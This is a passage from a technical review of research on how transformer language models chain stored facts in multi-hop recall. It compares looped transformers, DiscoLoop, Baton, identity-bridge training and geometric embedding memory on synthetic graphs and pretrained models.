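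Writing out the name also saves storage if embeddings are arbitrary labels, as in the pure lookup-table model. The label contains no facts, but the next pass can use it as a clean key to the same table, so the model needs one table instead of one per hop. The single copy that Johnston and colleagues measured with a chain of thought is therefore compatible with either kind of memory.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained one-layer models on 2,048 entities with embeddings of 256 numbers. With a chain of thought, the models were almost always right, even on four-hop questions with 16 relations. Without one, accuracy fell sharply as hops and relations increased. The comparison favours the chain of thought, because a single layer cannot do one lookup after another when answering directly, and the training data supplied every intermediate answer. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random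 values, the models failed on nearly all but the easiest tasks, even with a chain of thought. The models had only about 1,000 hidden units, too few to store up to 32,768 facts at one unit per fact, so they relied on learned embeddings to hold the facts.

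## What lets a model compose facts it has never seen composed?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) questions, whose facts appear in training only individually, are the hard test of composition. Standard transformers fail it almost completely because their upper layers don't store the facts needed for the second hop. Venuto and Venuto's placeholder tokens were meant to put a second copy of the facts in those layers. Most other fixes let both hops use the same copy, so the result of the first hop has to work as a key for looking up the next fact in it.

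### One set of layers for both hops

Wang and colleagues shared weights between the lower four and upper four layers of their model, so that a fact stored for one hop was also available for the other. With 12.6 composed examples per fact, the model learned to answer out-of-distribution questions, though much more slowly than in-distribution ones.

Sharing weights in this way amounts to running one block of four layers twice. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) varied the number of loops, using a graph with the same size and share of OOD facts as the one Wang and colleagues had used. A four-layer block that ran only once never learned to answer OOD questions, and neither did an ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two loops. With two loops, the model learned to answer them after about 7,000 passes through the data. With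 four, it needed only about 2,000 passes and less time overall, although each pass took longer. The four-loop model first memorised the training data, then learned ID questions, and made progress on OOD questions only when its ID accuracy was nearly perfect.

Zhang and colleagues also looped a four-layer block twice and tested it on several kinds of question:

| Looped model and data | Only the second fact is OOD | Both facts are OOD |
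|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented tokens | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented tokens | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, English text from Wikidata | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, English text from Wikidata | 74% | 62% |

The ordinary model had failed on both kinds of question with the invented tokens. In that model, the cosine similarity between the bridge's vector in layer 5 and the first layer's vector for the same entity was about zero. It rose to 0.81 in the looped model. The shared layers have to process both named entities and bridges from the first loop, so training pushes the two towards the same format. Looping therefore gives the model a second use of the memory and also supplies some of the missing conversion from value codes to key codes.

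### Longer chains than the training data contained

A looped model can run more loops after training than during it. Kohli and colleagues tested whether this lets it follow longer chains, using a smaller graph of 200 entities and 10 relations. They started training with single facts and two-hop questions, and added the next chain length whenever the model answered 95% of the held-out questions correctly. A model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops.

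The looped models trained on 15,000 questions for each chain length, whereas Yao and colleagues' ordinary transformers needed more examples for each additional hop, even with a similar curriculum. Most of the looped models' training went into the shortest chains. One model took more than 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four hops, then at most about 8,000 steps for each further hop up to 22.

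In a fairer comparison, the researchers trained several models on chains of up to 12 hops and tested them on longer ones. With extra loops, a model trained with six loops could follow 14 hops, and one trained with eight could follow 19. When the number of loops varied at random between two and eight during training, the model also reached 19.

Too many loops made the answers worse. As loops were added, the right answer's lead over its closest competitor grew and then shrank, and its peak was lower for longer chains. A little noise accumulating with each loop could explain this, but Kohli and colleagues did not test that explanation. The chains used only facts that had appeared in composed examples, so the results apply to longer chains, not to OOD facts.

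### A readable bridge that fails as a key

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, made the OOD test stricter. They created two graphs, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts, that shared 50 relations but no entities. Training covered all the single facts from both graphs, plus 10,000 two-hop questions about the first. The OOD questions were about the second graph, whose entities appeared in no two-hop training example.

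A plain looped transformer answered 71.1% of the ID questions correctly but only 8.3% of the OOD questions. After the first loop, the model gave the right bridge a probability of almost 1 on both kinds of question, so the first loop wasn't the problem. But the cosine similarity between the bridge's vector and its input embedding was only 0.33 on ID questions and 0.27 on OOD questions.

Fu and colleagues then changed this vector in the trained model, without further training, by blending it between the loops with the embedding of the entity it predicted. Blending in 10% of the embedding raised OOD accuracy from 8.3% to 25.9%, and blending in about 50% brought both ID and OOD accuracy close to 100%. The model had therefore found the right bridges and stored the facts where the second loop could use them, but it lacked a usable key to look them up.

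The plain lookup-table model can fail in the same way. In the worked example of a well-filled memory, the first lookup returns a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the right code. Like the transformer's bridge vector, it is easy to decode but seldom works as a key for the second lookup. The close match in numbers is probably a coincidence, because a transformer isn't a linear memory and the rest of its bridge vector may not be noise.

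DiscoLoop builds the repair into the network. After a loop, it decodes the vector h at each position and adds the result back:

h′ = h + α · norm(Σᵥ pᵥ(h) wᵥ)

Here pᵥ(h) is the probability the model would give to token v if it stopped at this point, wᵥ is that token's embedding, norm rescales the sum, and α sets its strength. If the bridge is John Lennon, his name is a single token, and the model gives that token all the probability, the sum is Lennon's embedding, which is the input the model would have received if it had written his name. In the lookup-table model's terms, the probabilities clean up the result by suppressing competitors, and the embeddings convert it into input codes.

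With this change, the model correctly answered nearly all ID and OOD questions. Its accuracy reached about 95% on OOD questions in simple English, such as "Finley's teacher's wife is", and about 65% on three-hop OOD questions, where the plain loop stayed near zero.

### Training each entity to map to itself

Lin and colleagues' identity bridge adds training examples that map b to b and leaves the network unchanged. In their simplified one-layer model, every token in the question adds a fixed amount to the score of each possible answer. Training on the identity example and the fact (b, r₂)→c makes the token b raise the scores of both b and c. The fact (a, r₁)→b only requires a to raise the score of b. But gradient descent tends to find solutions that reuse the same directions for several tasks. The easiest way for a to raise the score of b is through the direction that already raises the scores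 of b and c, so a raises the score of c too.

Lin and colleagues proved that, with one relation per hop and many entities, this makes the model answer every two-hop question correctly, and that it answers none without identity examples. The conversion happens during training, so the model does not need a second lookup when it answers.

A direct link from a to c is less useful when a has several bridges, because a then favours the answers reached through each of them. Lin and colleagues increased the number of first-hop relations from one to nine while keeping a single second-hop relation, and OOD accuracy fell steadily in the simplified model, in GPT-2 and in three more modern designs. Venuto and Venuto tried identity examples with 20 relations that could occur at either hop, again without composed examples. Their model got no two-hop questions right.

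Smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay recovered much of the lost accuracy. They also brought the vector the model forms after (a, r₁) closer to the one it forms after reading b, which didn't happen in a standard GPT-2. In these models, identity examples may therefore lead to a real conversion of the first vector into one that a second lookup could use.

### Three conditions

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, turned the two separate graphs into a tiny language with sentences like "a's r is b" and "a's r₁'s r₂ is c". They trained each model in two ways, one on predicting only the answer, as is usual in experiments with invented facts, and the other on predicting every token, as in real language models. With either kind of training, an ordinary eight-layer transformer, a plain looped transformer and DiscoLoop each got at most 1.2% of the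 OOD questions right.

The researchers therefore designed Baton, a family of looped models in which each position in the text has an extra slot. Between the two loops, the network decodes a prediction into an embedding, as DiscoLoop does, but writes it into the slot instead of adding it to the main vector. In the second loop, a position can read the slots of earlier positions but not its own.

Baton-H decodes the main vector at each position. Baton-Q₀ decodes a helper vector that has no training target of its own. The helper starts from the embedding of "is", the word that comes before the answer in every sentence, so after "a's r₁" it tends to predict the bridge, as a model would after reading "a's r₁ is". Baton-Q works the same way but writes the prediction one position earlier.

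Zhang and Chen propose that a model needs to meet three conditions to answer OOD questions:

1. **Same computation.** Both hops use the process by which the model recalls single facts.
2. **Bridge as embedding.** The second hop receives the bridge in the form it would have if the text had named it.
3. **No copying.** The position that gives the answer can't read a decoded answer from the first loop.

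The ordinary transformer uses different layers for each hop, so it doesn't apply the same computation to both. The plain loop passes on the bridge entity only as a hidden vector. DiscoLoop lets the second loop copy an answer from the first, and a model that can copy the answers to its training questions doesn't have to learn the second lookup.

To test the conditions, Zhang and Chen changed one at a time, with four training runs for each version. These are the average OOD accuracies:

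| Model and training | Change | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H, every token | None | 0% | 0% |
| | Restore the same computation | 93% | 6% |
| Baton-Q, answer only | None | 85% | 29% |
| | Prevent copying | 98% | 80% |
| Baton-Q₀, answer only | None | 100% | 99% |
| | Pass on a hidden vector instead of an embedding | 2% | 2% |

When Baton-H trains on every token, the vector that should predict the bridge instead has to predict the next word of the sentence, the relation r₂. Removing this one target let the model answer OOD questions, at least for a while.

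In Baton-Q, the slot placement lets the answer position copy the answer to a single-fact question. By the end of training, the model copied at least 98% of its single-fact answers about the second graph. Answering these questions no longer used the lookup that OOD questions depend on, and the lookup weakened. The model didn't copy its answers about the first graph, where composed sentences kept the lookup in use.

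In the most informative test, on Baton-Q₀, Zhang and Chen passed on the helper's hidden vector, rescaled to the usual length of an embedding. OOD accuracy fell from 99% to 2%, even though the vector predicted the right bridge for at least 99.9% of OOD questions. The second loop had the same facts available as before and lacked only the bridge's embedding. ID accuracy stayed above 90%. A network can therefore learn to use hidden vectors as keys for entities that have served as bridges in training, but this doesn't extend to other entities.

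Zhang and Chen predicted this result before they ran the test. But they worked out the conditions partly from the other models' failures, so those failures are weaker evidence for the conditions. Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee lasting success. With rotary position encoding, a common alternative way to represent each token's position in a transformer, Baton-Q₀'s average accuracy peaked at 99% and then fell to 82%, even with answer-only training.

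### The disagreement about DiscoLoop

Zhang and Chen's results for DiscoLoop contradict those of Fu and colleagues. Zhang and Chen ran it 32 times, with various settings and in both the original format and their own, and it never learned to answer OOD questions. In every run, the first loop memorised the answers to the composed training questions. In two runs, they replaced the decoded answer between the loops with a wrong entity, and the final answer changed to that entity at least 99% of the time. Replacing the decoded bridge had almost no effect.

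Fu and colleagues had also seen the first loop memorise these answers, but in their runs the memorising stopped after about 500 passes through the data, just as accuracy on new questions jumped. Zhang and Chen produced the same change by switching off the decoded embedding at the answer position, and DiscoLoop then reached 97% and 100% on OOD questions in two runs. Fu and colleagues don't report the model size or training settings for this task, and Zhang and Chen don't know why the original runs stopped copying. Both papers support the idea of passing on the bridge as an embedding, but it is doubtful that DiscoLoop reliably learns to use it.

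### What happens when every token is trained

The most worrying result for language models is that Baton-Q₀, which meets all three conditions, lost OOD accuracy when it trained on every token. Its accuracy peaked at 78% on average over six runs, then fell to 49% by the end, with individual runs ending between 14% and 86%. ID accuracy remained near 100%, so testing only ID questions wouldn't reveal the decline.

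The model still recalled every fact about the second graph, and in nearly all runs it still found the right bridge for at least 86% of the OOD questions. When Zhang and Chen wrote the true bridge into the slot, OOD accuracy rose by at most 18 percentage points. The model was therefore losing the ability to do the second lookup for entities that had never served as bridges.

Training on every token adds targets that the model can't fully predict. After "a's r₁'s", for example, the next word may be any of the bridge's ten relations, but only about two of them follow each such phrase in the training data. The model can reduce its loss by memorising which ones. Zhang and Chen suspected that this memorisation, or the randomness of the individual examples, might cause the decline. They replaced the unpredictable targets first with the frequencies in the training data, which removes the randomness,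 and then with equal probabilities for all valid continuations, which also removes the reason to memorise:

| Targets for the unpredictable words | Peak OOD accuracy | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| The actual next word | 78% | 49% |
| Frequencies in the training data | 93% | 73% |
| Equal probabilities | 93% | 58% |
| Equal probabilities, but no target for r₂ | 100% | 99% |
| No targets except the answer | 99% | 99% |

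Both changes raised peak accuracy, but neither prevented the decline. Dropping the target for r₂ prevented the decline when the other targets were equal probabilities. With ordinary targets, dropping the r₂ target raised the peak to 96%, but accuracy still fell to 61%, so other targets must also contribute to the decline. It isn't clear how predicting a relation of the bridge damages a later lookup.

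Doubling the number of composed sentences didn't help either, and in four runs the final accuracy fell from 52% to 29% on average. Changing weight decay, the learning rate or another optimizer setting late in training sometimes slowed the decline but didn't reliably stop it. Stopping at the peak would preserve the ability, but finding the peak requires testing on out-of-distribution (OOD) questions.

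### Why plain loops worked in earlier studies

Plain loops learned to answer OOD questions in some experiments but not in others. One clear difference is how many composed examples the models saw. The table counts them per fact that could appear in a composed example:

| Study | OOD facts | Composed examples per fact | Plain loop on OOD questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5% of one graph | 12.6 | Learned slowly |
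| Kohli and colleagues | 5% of one graph | 7.2 | Learned |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5% of one graph | 7.2 | 84% |
| Fu and colleagues | A separate graph | 2 | 8% |
| Zhang and Chen | A separate graph | 2 or 4 | At most 7% |

(The figure for Kohli and colleagues is 6.8 if one divides by all the facts, including the OOD ones.)

Zhang and Chen suggest that their plain loop may have failed because it had too few composed examples. This is possible, but the studies also differ in what they hold out. In the first three, an OOD fact involves entities that also have many ID facts. With 273,600 composed examples and 2,000 entities, each entity served as a bridge about 137 times on average, so the network could learn to use each entity's hidden vector as a key and apply it to a fact it had seen only on its own. In the last two studies, the bridges in OOD questions had never served as bridges in training.

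The runs with four composed examples per fact suggest that this difference matters. With answer-only training, the plain loop answered all the ID questions but peaked at about 2% on OOD questions, so it had learned to compose only for entities in the first graph. Each graph has 50,000 possible two-hop chains, so one could train on 35,000 of them, or seven per fact, to see whether a plain loop then succeeds on the separate graph.

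### How much of this applies to large models

Large models probably convert a bridge into a key more easily than these small ones do. Lin and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches something like an identity bridge, because models learn to copy and restate names. A well-known entity also appears in many roles in ordinary text, including as an unnamed bridge. The separate graph better represents obscure or newly taught entities, such as the fictional couples in Balesni and colleagues' experiment.

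Lin and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts in large models. They fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts, then gave them prompts that skipped the relation between novel and author, such as "the novel was born in the city of". Fine-tuning made the right two-hop answer more likely even with these prompts, and the increase was small for questions the models still got wrong. So a large model's success on new combinations may not come from a second lookup.

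Decoding the bridge into an embedding is harder in ordinary language than in the experiments. After "the performer of Imagine", the next word is usually a verb or a possessive, so a network that feeds back its next-word prediction won't necessarily feed back Lennon. Baton's helper vector avoids this by starting from "is", which works only because "is" comes before the answer in every sentence of the tiny language. Many names also have several tokens, and the embedding of "John" alone doesn't identify Lennon.

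Fu and colleagues tested DiscoLoop in real pretraining, using models with 440 million parameters and 20 billion tokens of text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven standard benchmarks, a plain loop averaged 49.3%, and PonderLM, which feeds back only decoded embeddings and not hidden vectors, averaged 49.8%. These are small differences between single training runs, and the benchmarks don't specifically measure two-hop recall.

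These experiments make it more plausible that looping could help a model like GPT-6 Astra chain facts, as Subramani suggested, but they also show that a loop alone may not be enough. It is even less certain whether large models decline as Baton-Q₀ did. They too train on every token, and their text contains many indirect mentions of entities followed by statements about them. But Baton-Q₀ trained on the same 20,000 sentences 3,000 times, whereas a large model trains on most of its text only a few times and may never reach the stage where the decline begins.

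## Can the arrangement of embeddings replace a chain of lookups?

Most of the repairs described so far keep the second lookup and give it a better key. A network could also skip that lookup if training placed an entity's embedding close to that of the answer to a multi-hop question about it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory, and found that it lets a transformer answer, in one forward pass, a symbolic question that would otherwise take a long chain of lookups. But answering that question only requires knowing which entities belong together. Finding the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" requires following particular relations in a particular order, and there is much less evidence that an arrangement of embeddings can do that.

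### Two rules for scoring a pair

Leave out the names of the relations for now, and treat the facts as a graph in which each entity is a node and each fact is an edge between two nodes. Given a node u, the model scores every node v as a possible continuation. In the pure lookup-table memory, the score is

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

where Φ(u) and Φ(v) are the nodes' arbitrary codes and the matrix W holds the edges. In the simplest geometric memory, it is

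Φ(u) · Φ(v)

There is no W, so the learned vectors have to store the facts. Each node's vector must overlap with its neighbours' vectors, which overlap with the vectors of their own neighbours. A node's vector may therefore end up close to that of a node several steps away, even if no training example included both nodes.

The second rule doesn't guarantee this. Three nodes in a row could have the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), where direct neighbours overlap but the first and third nodes don't. Long-range closeness requires a smoother arrangement, which the leading eigenvectors of the graph provide.

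### Seven nodes in a row

Take a centre with two arms of three nodes each:

a₃ – a₂ – a₁ – centre – b₁ – b₂ – b₃

Give each node a number. Multiplying this list by the graph's adjacency matrix replaces each number with the sum of the neighbours' numbers. An eigenvector is a list that this operation only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. These are the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues:

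| Node | First eigenvector (eigenvalue 1.85) | Second eigenvector (eigenvalue 1.41) | Score with a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₃ | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| a₂ | 0.71 | 1 | 0.38 |
| a₁ | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| centre | 1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| b₁ | 0.92 | −0.71 | −0.01 |
| b₂ | 0.71 | −1 | −0.13 |
| b₃ | 0.38 | −0.71 | −0.11 |

In the second eigenvector, for example, the values at a₂'s two neighbours sum to 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, which is 1.41 times the value at a₂. A large eigenvalue requires neighbours to have similar values, so the values change gradually along the graph. The second eigenvector is positive on one arm and negative on the other, and it gives a₁ and a₃ the same value although no edge joins them.

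The last column uses the two eigenvectors, each scaled to length 1 and weighted by its eigenvalue, as a two-number embedding. Suppose we want to know which way to go from the centre to reach a₃. In a lookup table, a₁ and b₁ both score zero with a₃, so we have to work back from a₃ through a₂. In the embedding, a₁ scores 0.34 with a₃ and b₁ scores −0.01, so a single comparison is enough to choose a₁.

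This long-range information makes true edges harder to distinguish from false ones. The only true neighbour of a₃ is a₂, which scores 0.38, barely more than a₁. The embedding still recovers every edge, provided that self-matches are excluded, but a little noise could produce a false one. Using all seven eigenvectors, weighted by their eigenvalues, would reproduce the adjacency matrix exactly and return a₁'s score to zero.

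### Ten thousand arms from one centre

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested the idea on much larger graphs of this shape, called path-star graphs, with up to 10,000 arms. Bachmann and Nagarajan had designed these graphs in 2024 as a task on which next-token training should fail. The model learned every edge, in both directions, as a two-token sequence. For 75% of the arms, it also learned to produce the path from the centre when given the arm's last node. The test used the other 25%.

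The first node after the centre is the hard one to predict, because each later node is the only continuation of the one before. In the strictest version, the researchers trained the model to predict only that first node, so it got no hints from the rest of the path. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, a 12-layer transformer predicted the first node correctly for up to 100% of the unseen arms. With 10,000 arms, a random guess would be right one time in 10,000. Mamba, an architecture that doesn't use attention, also succeeded.

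The paths had 6 to 10 hops by the paper's count, which includes the centre as a node, so working back from the end of the longest paths to the first node after the centre takes eight steps. A model that relied on lookups would have to learn all eight from the final answer alone. This should be very hard because nearly all wrong combinations score equally badly. With ten possible operations at each step, for example, there would be 100 million combinations to search.

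This argument rests on intuition rather than proof. Most theorems on the subject show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn, which doesn't establish that this one is. Training on shorter chains first would also make the task easier, as Yao and colleagues found, but all the paths in a path-star graph have the same length.

Better evidence comes from the control with frozen random embeddings, in which the model failed even after 50,000 passes through the data. It probably didn't fail for lack of capacity, since the 12 layers still had about 21 million trainable weights. The control shows that this model needed learned embeddings, but another network might still be able to learn the chain of lookups.

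In the trained embeddings, the last node of an arm was more similar to the first node of its own arm than to the first nodes of other arms, as expected. This was also true for arms the model had never seen in a path question.

When the researchers put the graph in the prompt instead, transformers did no better than chance, even with a few arms. Pretrained models, by contrast, combine ordinary facts more easily when the facts are in the prompt. The difference may arise because each prompt in the graph task described a new graph with new labels, so no fixed arrangement of embeddings could help.

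### Four explanations that fail

It isn't obvious why training should produce such an arrangement when a lookup table would fit the edges just as well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four possible reasons, partly on tiny graphs such as a ring of 15 nodes.

The arrangement also formed in models trained only on single edges, so models don't need training on path questions to encode long-range structure. When the researchers fine-tuned one of these models on path questions, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen arms, then got worse.

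For the tiny graphs, a lack of room for a lookup table can't explain the arrangement, because the same networks stored every edge when their embeddings were frozen. The arrangement also formed in vectors of 512 numbers, far more than 15 nodes need, and without weight decay or dropout (which randomly switches off parts of a network during training).

A wide network with frozen embeddings and a high learning rate fit a lookup table in two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took 100 to 200. This is some evidence against the idea that a lookup table is harder for gradient descent to find. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the arrangement formed at lower learning rates, and narrower networks needed hundreds of steps or more to fit the lookup table.

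Finally, the arrangement might describe the graph more compactly than a lookup table. By the paper's formulas, a ring of 15 nodes takes about 59 bits as a table of one-way edges, about 117 as a table that stores both directions, and about 87 as a two-dimensional arrangement. So the arrangement saves at most about half, and it also formed in small transformers that had seen the edges in only one direction.

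How the network stores the ring depends on the initial embeddings and the training settings. The researchers normally drew the initial embeddings from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. When they raised this to 1, with a low learning rate and no regularisation, the network stored the ring purely as a lookup table. A higher learning rate, weight decay or dropout made the storage more geometric again. Small initial weights and weight decay also helped Lin and colleagues' models answer two-hop questions with identity examples, so the same conditions may favour both geometric storage and two-hop recall.

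### Why the leading eigenvectors survive

The researchers can partly explain the arrangement in a simpler network that has only embeddings and scores pairs by their dot product. With no middle layer, it can't store an ordinary lookup table. If V is the matrix of embeddings, one training step changes it by

ΔV = η C V, with C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, D⁻¹A holds the true probability of each neighbour, and P holds the probabilities the model predicts. Each node's vector moves towards the nodes whose probability the model underestimates and away from those whose probability it overestimates.

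If the initial vectors are random and long enough, each node's vector overlaps almost only with itself, so the model predicts that every node is followed by itself. C then shrinks the embeddings in nearly all directions, but at different speeds. In the ring of 15 nodes, the pattern that changes most gently around the ring initially shrinks at about 1/23 the rate of the most jagged one. As the jagged patterns fade, the vectors overlap more and the predictions spread to other nodes. This nearly stops the shrinking along the leading eigenvectors, so those patterns remain. The ring has two such patterns, the sine and cosine of a node's angle, which together place the nodes on a circle.

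Earlier theories required a narrow embedding, regularisation or multi-step training examples to produce this result. The new account needs none of these, but it is informal. It assumes, based on observation, that converting scores into probabilities barely changes the eigenvectors. Very long training may also make all the vectors alike, so it may be necessary to stop early.

A network without a middle layer can't show why geometric storage prevails when a lookup table is also possible. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers also tend toward geometric storage but mix it with lookup storage, because transformers' embeddings are arranged less tidily than those of the simple network. They leave open what determines the mixture.

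### Rows and rings without visible geometry

A geometric memory can be hard to recognise. In the row of seven nodes, the most negative eigenvalue is −1.85, and the entries of its eigenvector have the same sizes as those of the first eigenvector but alternate in sign (0.38, −0.71, 0.92, −1 and so on). This pattern puts neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. Networks with a middle layer can use such zigzag patterns to cancel each node's tendency to predict itself.

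Adding an edge from every node to itself raises all the eigenvalues by 1, so the largest becomes 2.85 and the most negative only −0.85. When the researchers added these edges to a ring, the zigzag mostly disappeared. An edge from b to itself is the same as an identity example, and they suggest this might be why identity examples help with two-hop questions.

Zigzags may account for some of the evidence against geometric memory. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained eight-layer transformers on graphs of 60 nodes until they had memorised practically every edge. They then measured whether nodes that were further apart in the graph also had more distant vectors in the final layer, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement:

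| Graph | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ring | 0.04 |
| Row | 0.04 |
| Three edges per node, placed at random | 0.33 |
| "Small world" (mostly local edges, some long-range) | 0.63 |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that memorising a graph doesn't by itself produce geometry. They argue that in a row or ring, naming the next node works the same way for every node, so many different arrangements of the embeddings fit equally well.

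But zigzags are strongest in graphs like a row or a ring of 60 nodes, and a correlation of distances would miss them. The main test of rows and rings also used one-way edges. The distance between two vectors is the same in both directions, whereas in a one-way ring of 60 nodes, reaching the next node takes one step and returning takes 59. Two-way edges gave the same ranking of graphs, so direction isn't the whole explanation. The study at least shows that one can't take geometric memory for granted, even in a small transformer that recalls every fact.

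Both groups warn against relying on pictures of embeddings, because software that projects the vectors into two or three dimensions can make it look as if they form a global shape when they don't.

### All of a subject's facts in one vector

The graphs so far have no named relations. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a different kind of geometric memory, in which a subject's embedding contains the answers to every question about it, and the MLP selects one. In their hand-built version, John Lennon's embedding has a block of numbers for each relation, such as spouse or mother, and each block encodes the answer as +1s and −1s. Attention adds the relation in the question to this vector. In the blocks for every other relation, the MLP subtracts at least 2 from the size of each entry, and its hidden units turn negative results into zero, so only the requested answer is left.

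To test whether training produces an arrangement like the hand-built one, the researchers taught one-layer transformers random facts about 4,096 entities. With 16 relations, the hand-built version needs embeddings of 1,153 numbers. The trained models recalled every fact with embeddings of 128 numbers, so the answers must overlap within each embedding rather than sit in separate blocks. Models with frozen random embeddings needed 512.

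The researchers could read the answers from the trained embeddings with a simple linear map for each relation, even for subjects they had not used to fit the map. When they altered one answer in an embedding, the model's output changed for that relation, while its other answers mostly stayed the same.

The swap test is the clearest evidence that the facts were in the embeddings. The researchers froze the trained MLP, drew a new set of random facts, and calculated new subject embeddings from which the same linear maps would read the new answers. Without further training, the frozen MLP correctly answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts. An MLP that stored the old facts as keys and values would have scored at chance, as the model trained with frozen embeddings did.

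Models with embeddings that were too small made the errors expected from this kind of storage. A model with 48-number embeddings answered 59% of the questions correctly, and 84% of its wrong answers were other facts about the same subject, such as Lennon's mother instead of his spouse. The share expected by chance is 0.4%, and the share in a frozen-embedding model with similar accuracy was 39%.

This mechanism makes single facts easy to recall but doesn't perform the second hop. When the hand-built MLP selects Lennon as the performer of Imagine, it returns only the code that identifies him as an answer. The network still has to write his name or convert this code into his embedding within the forward pass, as DiscoLoop and Baton do.

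### What linear probes find in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this kind of storage in five pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B. Their dataset covered 42 relations and 4,610 real entities, made up of people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to turn the vector at the end of the subject's name into the output vector for the answer's first token.

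The probes worked well on subjects they hadn't seen. On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, they ranked the right token first among the whole vocabulary in 53 to 55% of cases, compared with 14 to 18% for always giving the most common answer. But accuracy varied greatly by relation. It was about 85% for the language a person speaks and only 30 to 40% for place of birth. A name often suggests a language, so some of the success may come from such clues rather than stored facts about the individual.

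The authors call this evidence correlational because they didn't test whether the models use what the probes read. The probes did best in the middle and later layers. For people, their score, which would be 1 if the right token always ranked first, rose from 0.44 at the input to 0.69 at the best layer. Lookups in the lower MLPs could have added the missing answers to the vector, so the result is compatible with both a lookup table and geometric storage.

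### Closeness does not name a relation

A path-star question never specifies a relation. Once the centre is removed, the arms are separate, so the model only has to recognise which arm a node belongs to. But for the Imagine question, an embedding that placed Yoko Ono near the song would probably also place Lennon's mother Julia near it, because both are two steps away through Lennon. The dot product can't distinguish "spouse of the performer" from "mother of the performer".

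Closeness between embeddings can narrow the possible answers only if the graph is sparse. In Wang and colleagues' random facts, up to 400 of the 2,000 entities are two steps from any given entity, and nearly all are within three. Their ordinary transformers learned embeddings freely and still failed the OOD questions, so learned embeddings are evidently not enough to compose arbitrary relations.

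Some named relations can be represented by arranging entities in space. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) taught a small transformer about 2,048 entities in three circular orders, with relations such as "two places clockwise". The model's internal vectors formed rings. Each of these relations is a fixed shift around a ring, so following two of them adds their shifts. Relations between days of the week also fit on a ring, but relations such as "spouse" and "performer" don't.

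The same experiment shows a disadvantage of storing facts in a shared arrangement. When Nishi and colleagues edited the weights to change one fact, the edit also distorted the positions of other entities, and the model got worse at recalling and inferring facts about those entities. The damage was greater when the edit moved an entity farther around the ring. They found similar effects in pretrained Llama and Mamba models, for example after editing facts about the days of the week.

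Even where closeness is the right kind of information, it is approximate. It could lead a model to falsely connect entities that merely have similar neighbours, a risk that Noroozizadeh and colleagues mention. It could also let a model answer correctly without using a bridge entity, much like the shortcuts that researchers try to exclude from their tests. But removing questions whose first entity and answer share a document wouldn't exclude this shortcut, because the closeness can form from separate facts.

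The large path-star graphs also required training on every edge in both directions. The transformer struggled even to trace a path back to the centre when trained only on forward edges. Training only on backward edges sometimes let it do that, but it still failed to find the path outwards. In tiny graphs, a geometric arrangement formed from one-way edges, so the model may need reverse edges to use the arrangement rather than to form it. Ordinary text often states a fact in only one direction, particularly if the subject is obscure.

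Other graph shapes are harder. When the researchers gave each node along the arms two children, accuracy remained above chance but was much lower if the test branches shared no nodes with the training paths. They haven't shown the effect in natural language, where names have several tokens and sentences express the same relation in many ways.
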